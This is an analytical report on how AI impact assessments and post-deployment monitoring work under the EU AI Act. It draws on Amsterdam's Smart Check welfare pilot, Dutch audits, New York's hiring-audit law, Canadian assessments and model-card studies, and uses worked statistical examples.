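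The question about reach can lead assessors to underrate harm to small groups. Suppose the score wrongly flags 98 people in a group of 500 claimants. That is nearly one in five of the group, but only 0.2% of the office's caseload. An assessor who measures reach against the whole caseload would rate it as low, even though the harm to the group is serious. The office can avoid this by rating the harm within each group as well as across the whole caseload.

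The second rating, made after the office has chosen its measures, may also be too optimistic. The office might promise that a reviewer will check every suspension within five days, and lower the risk rating to medium on that basis. With 5,700 flags and 200 reviews a week, it could keep that promise for only a small share of the families. An assessor should count a measure only if the office has the staff to carry it out.

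Some other published methods do calculate a number for each right, from the severity and probability of a harm. A number makes it easier to compare many projects and to see whether a measure to reduce harm has changed anything. But it can't be more accurate than the judgments that produced it, and readers may trust it more than a word such as "high".

### The people who give the answers

Software can organise the assessment but cannot check whether the answers are true. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a program that the Catalan authority, APDCAT, released in October 2026. It takes the user through six steps, from basic facts about the project and the system to the ratings, the measures and the remaining risk. APDCAT warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". If the second office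 enters "helps staff choose files", the program cannot detect that payments stop. The user also selects which rights the system affects, so a right that nobody selects gets no rating.

The Act relies on self-assessment, and there are good reasons for it. The deployer already knows its own procedures, whereas an outside inspector would have to learn them. Thousands of organisations may need an assessment, and requiring a regulator to approve each one would probably cause delays. Staff may also discover a mismatch when they write down what they do.

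The obvious drawback is that the office judging the danger to claimants also expects to save money. By the time it fills in the form, it may already have signed the contract and announced the savings. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the legal non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against treating the assessment as a checklist or a justification after the fact. The guide divides the work into five phases.

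Longer forms won't necessarily solve the problem. According to Rijo, the Polytechnic University of Turin said that four real cases in Catalonia had shown how to streamline the process by avoiding long checklists. Yet the combined Catalan template is 64 pages long. An official who has to complete a form of that length will be tempted to paste in the supplier's text, and the form will then describe the intended use instead of the actual use.

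People outside the project can notice things that staff overlook. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, although Recital 96 suggests they could involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups, particularly in the public sector. Mantelero's guidance has a chapter on participation, and CECU calls for participation to be active and to affect the outcome. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, says its members are particularly well placed to advise on these assessments because of their broad human rights mandate and their role under the Act.

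Claimants at the second office could explain, for example, that someone with three casual jobs needs weeks to collect proof of earnings. But they can only comment on the plan the office shows them. If the consultation paper describes a tool for "prioritising reviews", they will discuss whether the reviews are fair and will not mention rent.

The authority that receives the assessment could compare it with the provider's instructions. It would need staff with time to read both, and Article 27 does not oblige the office deploying the system to wait for their answer. EU research projects have more protection in this respect, because ethics reviewers outside the project examine the proposal and, under Mantelero's checklist, should ask for an assessment if the proposal lacks one.

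An office could get a second opinion without waiting for a regulator by asking a caseworker who had no part in planning the project to test the written procedure. The caseworker would follow it to the end for an invented claimant with a high score, checking each step against the supplier's instructions. At the second office this might take an afternoon, and the caseworker would find the mismatch at the step where the software stops the payment before any reviewer has opened the file.

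## How assessment after deployment is meant to find it

A caseworker who walks through the written procedure before launch can find only the mismatches it already contains, and the first benefits office had none until its backlog grew. An assessment can also go out of date when the software company updates the model, parliament changes the entitlement rules, or different people start to apply. Lifecycle assessment means repeating the work from design until the system's last day of use, so that somebody notices when something changes.

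### What the AI Act requires after launch

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider has to identify the risks of the intended purpose, estimate the risks of that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, look for further risks in data from actual use, and take measures. The text is unclear about whether these measures must address misuse. The step about measures mentions only the risks of the intended purpose, but a later paragraph calls for reducing every risk the provider has identified and evaluated. The broader reading makes more sense, because otherwise a provider would have to estimate the danger of suspended payments but could then ignore it. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information,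 so it does not cover a shortage of reviewers in a customer's office.

Article 72, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a written plan. Deployers "may" supply some of this data, but the article does not require them to. A software company could receive error reports from the benefits office for years and never learn that payments had stopped. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template for the plan. The amended text replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for sensitive uses start to apply.

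Under Article 26(5), the deployer has its own duty to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. Read literally, the duty to suspend applies only to an office that follows the instructions. An office that ignores them gets no express order to stop, even though the mismatch between use and intended purpose is worst there. Lawmakers may have seen no need for such an order because ignoring the instructions already breaches Article 26(1).

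Under Article 27(2), in the text the European Commission reproduces, a deployer must update its fundamental rights impact assessment only if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. Someone working for the deployer therefore has to compare the assessment with current practice. The paragraph on notifying the authority does not mention updates, so the authority may be left with the old version.

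Article 73 covers serious incidents, which, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the infringement is widespread or critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The provider must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities. The authority has seven days to act. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider first, and must report the incident itself if it cannot reach the provider. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it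 has not answered within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Incident reporting suits single, obvious failures. A caseworker would see one family's wrongly suspended payment as an ordinary error, because the office has always made some. The office would discover that such errors had doubled among migrants only by counting them.

*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of new laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as in force since 2 August 2026 for systems in regulated products. If that is right, providers of these systems must already monitor compliance with requirements that will not bind them until August 2028.

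### A monitoring routine for the benefits office

The Act says who must monitor but very little about how. The benefits office could do it in five steps:

1. Record the approved use on one page: what the score is for, who sees it, what may happen to a claimant because of it, the model version, the threshold, and the error rates by group.
2. Log actual uses, including who opened or exported a score and what they did with the file next.
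3. Compare the incoming files, the share of people flagged and the error rates in each group with the approved baseline.
4. Decide in advance which changes will trigger a review.
5. Name a person who may stop the system, and write down how staff will work without it.

The second step takes more than the system's own logs, which Article 26(6) tells deployers to keep for at least six months. Those logs contain the scores, but the suspensions are in the payment software, and someone has to join the two by file number. Once that is done, the mismatch in the invented office becomes easy to find. The office counts the payments that stopped before a reviewer had opened the file. The approved use allows none, so a single case is enough to start a review. Changes in the people or in the model are harder to see and come to light later, as these invented triggers show:

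| What the office watches | When it knows | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped before a review | The same day | One case |
| Departments that receive the score | The same day | A department missing from the approved list |
| Share of claimants with irregular earnings | Each month | A change of five percentage points |
| Share of each group flagged | Each month | A rise of a quarter |
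| False positive rate in each group | After several months | A rise too large to blame on chance |

The office should set the triggers before launch, because managers will find it easier to dismiss a bad figure once the system is saving money. For the same reason, the person who can stop the system should not also be responsible for the savings. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But those people will find it hard to use that authority if the office has dismissed the reviewers who used to choose files without a score.

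To compare groups, the office needs to know who belongs to each. Some of this information, such as ethnic origin or health, has special protection under data protection law. Since July 2026 the amended Act on EUR-Lex has allowed deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require it. They may use the data only if other data would not work, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An office that wants to repeat the comparison next year could keep the totals for each group and delete the individual records.

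### How many files it takes to notice a change

Suppose the score wrongly flagged 5% of correct files when the office approved it, and the rate has since risen to 10%. The office compares a sample of correct files from before with an equal sample from now. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate really has doubled (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of correct files needed in each sample is roughly

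n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. With 0.05 and 0.10, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

That is manageable for the caseload as a whole. But if the rate has doubled only among a group that makes up 4% of people with correct files, a random sample has to be large enough to contain 430 of them:

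430 / 0.04 ≈ 11,000

An office that can check 20 randomly chosen files a week would need more than ten years to collect one such sample. If it drew files only from that group, it would need about five months. An office that chooses not to record group membership, perhaps to protect privacy, cannot do this.

Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 5% to 6%, takes far more data, about 8,100 correct files in each sample. But if the original test covered the same kind of claimants and was so large that the 5% is practically certain, about 185 new files are enough to detect a doubling.

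Frequent checks bring false alarms. If the office tests ten groups every month at the 5% level, it runs 120 tests a year and can expect about six alarms even if nothing has changed. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but the office would then miss more real changes. Since an unnecessary review takes some staff time and an unnoticed fault may leave families unable to pay their rent, the office might sensibly accept more false alarms instead. Accepting a false alarm in one test out of five reduces the sample needed from 430 to about 250. An alarm at that level should lead someone to look at the files, while a decision to end the project needs firmer evidence.

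### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The calculation assumes that the office knows which files were correct, but it may learn this only months later, after a review and perhaps an appeal. The cases it settles first are also not typical, because claimants with tidy records may clear themselves within days while someone with three casual jobs is still collecting payslips. If the office compares all of January's suspensions with the few from April that it has settled, it may mistake this difference in timing for a change in the model. It should compare January's cases after three months with April's after three months. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short, because an office may have deleted the score by the time a court decides that the suspension was wrong.

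Missing outcomes do more damage, because an office may record them as successes. In the earlier example, the score flags 114 of 1,000 claimants, and 16 of those files contain a mistake. Suppose 30 of the other 98 claimants never answer the office's letter, because they have moved, are ill or have given up. If staff close these cases as "not entitled", the records will show 46 right flags instead of 16. The share of flags that are right will appear to be

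46 / 114 ≈ 40%

when it is really 14%. The more people give up, the better the score will look. The office should count unanswered cases separately and try to trace a random sample of them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that it also wanted to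 keep applicants out of debt, because people who receive too much welfare have to pay back the excess.

The city prepared thoroughly. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff could explain. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, mentions a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, work instructions and training against automation bias.

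Comments from the Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the project, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### Correcting the bias

The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and group results from the city, compares four measures for the original model:

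| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The two measures differ so much because a large share of the cases in the data merited investigation. Few ordinary applicants do, so the two measures would be much closer among them.

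In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

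The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation. This made inputs that correlated with nationality less useful for the model's predictions. The difference between the two groups nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse after the correction.

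#### The live pilot

The corrected model processed nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and the rate for women was 22% higher, it would wrongly flag 12.2% of women. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 3,200 people of each sex, and the pilot would have 800 of each if it were evenly split.

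The accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a human also reviewed them. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register describes a check by an enforcement officer after the model had flagged someone, which may be the review the Pulitzer Center's article mentions. Such a check can show that a flag was wrong, but not whether a caseworker would have made the same mistake.

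In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said a pilot with so much bias would have been "very difficult to justify". Staff had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but their manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that they could not rule out discrimination. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

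The city last changed the register entry in September 2025, and the entry still contained two claims that the pilot had contradicted: that the model treats almost all groups more equally than staff do, and that it is better than staff at choosing applications.

#### How supporters and critics read it

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people, and thinks progress requires trial and error. The city has several times postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers, which supports their complaint.

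Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that equal treatment of broad groups could hide unfairness to narrower ones, such as migrant women. He thinks the whole aim is mistaken, and asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, would have liked to discuss spending the money on more personal contact with residents. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam followed all the usual advice on responsible AI and still deployed a biased system.

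The pilot worked as monitoring, revealing the reversed bias that the old applications had given no sign of. The city had decided beforehand to judge the model on bias and accuracy, measured both on real applicants, and had an official willing to act on the result. But it did not check whether the model treated parents differently, and the journalists discovered that disparity later. The pilot also put applicants at risk, since those it wrongly flagged could face a real investigation.

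### Finding out what people use a general model for

Amsterdam knew what to measure because Smart Check had one task, but the provider of a general-purpose AI model first has to find out how people use it. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can specify fair outcomes for such a model in advance, because fairness depends on the context. They propose regulating how information is gathered instead. Providers should disclose whom they supply, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the effects, and should examine how their development choices later affect fairness. Deployers should disclose information about their users and test the model, the decisions people make with it, and its wider effects on society.

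A test of the model alone could miss much of the harm. Speech-recognition systems, for example, make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Raman and colleagues point out that if a court uses such a system for its transcripts, the errors can enter the official record and affect a judgment. How much an error rate matters therefore depends on how the system is used, which the provider may not know.

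A provider could find out what its model is used for by sampling conversations, removing names and other identifying details, and having a model describe each task in one sentence. It would then group similar descriptions and count them. If one group was "deciding which benefit claims look suspicious", the provider could write a test for that task, compare results for different kinds of claimants, and warn its customers or block the use. It could repeat the test after each update of the model. Incident reports may reveal other uses. According to Latham & Watkins, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

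This monitoring covers people who may have told a chatbot about their illnesses, debts or colleagues. Removing names does not always protect them, because the details of a story can identify someone. If a provider protects users by hiding any group of conversations that comes from fewer than, say, 1,000 people, it will miss 30 caseworkers who paste claimants' files into the assistant, even though their use may do far more harm than much more common uses, such as asking for recipes.

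Searching directly for a rare use is more intrusive. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations concern decisions on benefits, and an automatic filter flags 90% of them but also 1% of the rest. To find the 90 relevant conversations, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 irrelevant ones, including private messages from thousands of people.

A deployer can often learn more with less surveillance, because it can ask its own staff. The manager of those 30 caseworkers could ask them every month which tasks they give the assistant and compare their answers with a list of approved uses. They will answer honestly only if admitting to a new use leads to a test of that use rather than a reprimand. Otherwise they may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, where the office keeps no log.

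## Whether assessments are carried out and what they catch

None of the AI providers and deployers that FRA interviewed for its December 2025 report assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. FRA conducted 38 interviews about AI systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviews were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with outside experts.

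The organisations mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, often informally. One provider of hiring software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. A deployer of a tool that searches for information on asylum seekers' home countries said it was an "unspoken premise" that the tool did not compromise the right to asylum.

Interviewees often overlooked the right most directly at stake. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In public benefits, nobody mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, though one provider said people could lose income. So people can notice a harm without knowing the legal term for it, and a list of rights would help them less than FRA's findings might suggest. But others missed the harm itself.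 The provider of a dialect-detection system for asylum cases saw no risk to the right to asylum, but then said the evidence the system gathered might influence the decision.

Interviewees said they relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA could not establish why organisations had chosen most of their measures or whether anyone had tested them. The résumé experiment, in which reviewers copied biased recommendations, suggests that oversight alone is a weak safeguard. Some interviewees also mentioned technical measures to keep users within the intended purpose, which address use outside that purpose more directly.

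Even a completed assessment may achieve little. One employer measured gender and age bias in its AI system, which raised awareness but led to no new processes or policies. Two audits of a system that rates prisoners' risks found no bias related to the variables it used, but an outside expert told FRA that the system seemed to give Roma prisoners higher scores. The audits and the expert could both be right, because an audit of a system's variables can miss bias against a group that those variables don't identify.

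The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems did not apply at the time of the interviews and still do not, so the missing assessments did not breach the Act. The sample is too small to represent all providers and deployers. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

Two other interview studies found similar gaps. For *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab interviewed 15 people who develop or assess AI in Dutch public bodies. Most of the projects had no official or clear process for assessing impact. Almost all interviewees knew the general principles of responsible AI, but most said that nobody had turned them into usable steps, or that the scoring systems were too strict. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De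 Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners about projects across 23 countries. Teams often gave fairness lower priority than performance, deadlines and missing features.

### Dutch government audits

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government bodies to list their AI systems. They reported 433, including 120 in use and 167 current experiments. The bodies said they had documented a risk assessment for 132 of these 287 systems (46%), had made none for 81, and did not know whether they had made one for the other 74. If these answers are correct, between 46% and 72% of the systems had an assessment. The bodies had made no assessment for a third of the systems they considered high-risk.

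These figures probably overstate how many systems had an assessment that covered people's rights in general. Most of the assessments concerned privacy, and some were quick scans or business cases. The auditors did not check the answers or read the assessments. They also left out civil servants' use of chatbots on their own accounts, which is probably among the uses least likely to have been assessed.

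Some bodies explained that a system was still at an early stage. Others said they had made no assessment, or did not know of one, because the system used only public information or no personal data. FRA heard a similar explanation about software that estimates whether a report to the police is false. According to one expert, the deployer had made no assessment because it thought the system processed no personal data. Another expert disagreed, but being suspected of lying affects a burglary victim whether or not the system processes personal data.

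The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports that three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, but one classified it as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. The auditors note that all three could be right, because the organisations may have used it for different purposes. But Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, sees an incentive to choose the lowest category and avoid the stricter requirements. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems met expectations, sometimes because they had not set goals in advance.

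The Netherlands Court of Audit found more when it examined systems itself. In its audit of nine government algorithms, published in 2022, only three met all its basic requirements. The court concluded that responsible use was possible but did not always happen, according to its *Documents* page.

A later audit shows that safeguards can exist even when a required assessment is missing. Dutch police use an algorithm called iTrechter to search sensor data, such as number plates read by roadside cameras, for patterns that might indicate crime. Officers then decide which cars to stop. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) found that the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for iTrechter, but that they had most of the 48 risks it tested wholly or partly under control. A prosecutor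 has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

The substitute procedure had gaps that a full assessment might have closed. Its form had no question about whether the police were allowed to use the data for the profile's purpose, and it did not cover indirect discrimination. For some profiles, the police had not properly explained why they needed the data. The auditors found that the police had many controls, but could not say how often a flag led officers to stop an innocent driver, because the police did not track what happened after the algorithm flagged a car.

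### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 / 30 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although discrimination law may still apply.

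*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law.

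The New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The 17 cases are not proven breaches, but the difference suggests that the department's count was a poor measure of compliance.

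Even a published audit may not describe the employer that published it. The city's rules let employers rely on an audit of several employers' combined data if they contributed their own data or have never used the tool. In an invented example, employer A's tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, while the same tool at employer B selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The combined ratio for women is

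(420 / 1,100) / (450 / 1,100) ≈ 0.93

At employer B alone, it is 0.4. Both employers could publish the reassuring figure, and an applicant to employer B could not discover the problem.

### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments have to publish the results of their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so outsiders can look for missing ones. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University released a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tested. The federal government had published around 20 assessments by then. The register includes tools that the assessment rules do not cover, such as older systems and research projects, so the difference between the two numbers is not a count of violations.

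At least one missing assessment was for a sensitive use. In 2021 the Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI services to help recruit executives without completing one.

A published form shows whether the department considers a decision easy to reverse, but not how long applicants actually wait for a correction. Reviewers of these forms can therefore more easily establish what departments disclosed than whether anyone received a fairer decision.

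### What model cards say about intended use

Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, with a section on intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. A deployer that read this section before buying a model might notice, with almost no effort, that its planned use didn't match the intended ones.

Developers often leave out the information a deployer needs. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were much less likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation, which would help a deployer judge whether a model suits a new use.

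*RiskRAG*, a 2025 study by Pooja Rao and colleagues, found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks and that 96% of those copied material from a small set of other cards, so fewer than 1% of all cards described risks without copying. Copying can be reasonable, since many models are variants of an earlier one and share its faults. But developers often make a variant for a new task, which the original card may not cover.

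Model cards that do describe intended uses can be hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas*, another 2025 study, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and found usage information under 97 different headings. A purchasing officer comparing ten models may easily miss a warning.

These studies examined the documents, not what people did with the models, so they cannot show how often users ignored a stated limit or whether a clearer card would have stopped them.

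### Tests of whether assessors foresee harm

Several experiments have tested whether software can help people think of possible harms. *Farsight*, a 2024 study by Zijie Wang and colleagues, tested a tool that shows developers news reports of related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms. After using it, the 42 participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own. *RiskRAG* presents a tool that drafts risk reports from model cards and 600 real incidents. In its final study, with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, the reports led participants to choose a model for a given application more carefully.

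Neither study followed the applications into use to see which harms occurred. Such tests seem to be very rare for both people and language models. Allmendinger and colleagues came closer by comparing actual AI incidents with companies' risk reports. But those reports were for investors, and a company may foresee a harm to the public without mentioning it to shareholders.

A proper test would have assessors list the uses and harms they expect, seal the list, and compare it two years later with what happened. Suppose eight kinds of harm occur. An assessor who listed 40 possible harms, including six of the eight, would have foreseen 75% of the harms, and 15% of the list would have come true. A language model that listed 400 might include all eight, but only 2% of its list would have come true. The longer list would score better if the test counted only missed harms, but a benefits office with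 too few reviewers could not act on 400 warnings.

The test can also make the most useful prediction on the list look like a false alarm. If the office reads a warning about evictions and decides to keep paying claimants, no evictions follow. The researchers could avoid this by keeping the list from the office, but that would be hard to defend if the list included serious harms. A safer way is to give assessors the original plans of systems whose later history is already known. This is harder to do with language models, because their training data may include accounts of a well-known failure such as the Dutch childcare scandal, and their answers could then repeat those accounts instead of predicting the failure from the plans.

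### Paperwork, improvements and public records

Critics who regard impact assessments as paperwork can point to the copied risk sections and quick scans. One Dutch organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that accountability tasks take up so much of developers' time that they can paralyse their work. Others said that a full assessment takes a long time and that they were unsure when it was good enough. Small organisations feel the burden most. The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, observes that they more often lag behind because they have limited capacity to manage new technology as well as use it.

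Older kinds of impact assessment have had the same problems. Skoric and colleagues note that critics of environmental assessments complain of poor public consultation, low-quality reports and too little monitoring, even though many countries have long required these assessments by law. Making AI assessments compulsory will therefore increase their number but not necessarily improve their quality.

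Supporters reply that a serious examination usually finds something to fix. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that every system their organisation examined could be improved in concrete ways, and that every project produced recommendations. As auditors, they have an interest in saying so, and recommendations help only if someone acts on them. However, the Inter-American Development Bank did adopt their ethics screening for AI projects, designed for the Covid-19 emergency, as a standing internal tool.

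Assessments can also create records that outsiders use later. A court-ordered examination of Buenos Aires's facial recognition system found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives that the law limited it to. A court declared the system unconstitutional. This is one of the clearest cases of an examination exposing a mismatch between intended and actual use and leading to a remedy. But the examiners looked at how officials had used the system, and only after campaigners had sued. An impact assessment written before launch would have recorded the official plan to search for fugitives.

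The Dutch bodies had entered only 22 of their 433 systems in the public Algorithm Register, although they did not have to register all of them. Besides the child-welfare audit, Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a national system that matched job seekers with vacancies in a Latin American country. The system's database covered more than 25,000 people, but the audit report was never made public. They argue that publication, not regulation, makes an audit a means of accountability. New York's experience suggests that where publication is required, an authority also needs to look for missing reports.

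Assessments can be mere paperwork in some organisations and useful in others. Amsterdam used its assessments and pilot to decide whether to continue, but an office that has already announced the savings it expects from a model may want only a completed form. The available studies do not show which is more common.

Simply comparing assessed and unassessed systems does not show how much assessments help, because the two groups may differ in risk to begin with. Suppose organisations assess only their most dangerous systems, and this cuts wrongful decisions from 20 per 1,000 people to 10. If the safer, unassessed systems cause two per 1,000, the assessed systems will look five times as harmful, even though assessment halved their harm.

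A government could test more reliably whether assessments reduce wrongful decisions by choosing at random which systems to assess first. If a ministry had 60 similar systems waiting and enough staff to assess 30 this year, it could draw lots and compare wrongful decisions in the two groups a year later. Independent reviewers would have to count these decisions the same way in both groups. Otherwise, a good assessment might look like a failure because it led an office to set up a complaints desk and record more of its mistakes.
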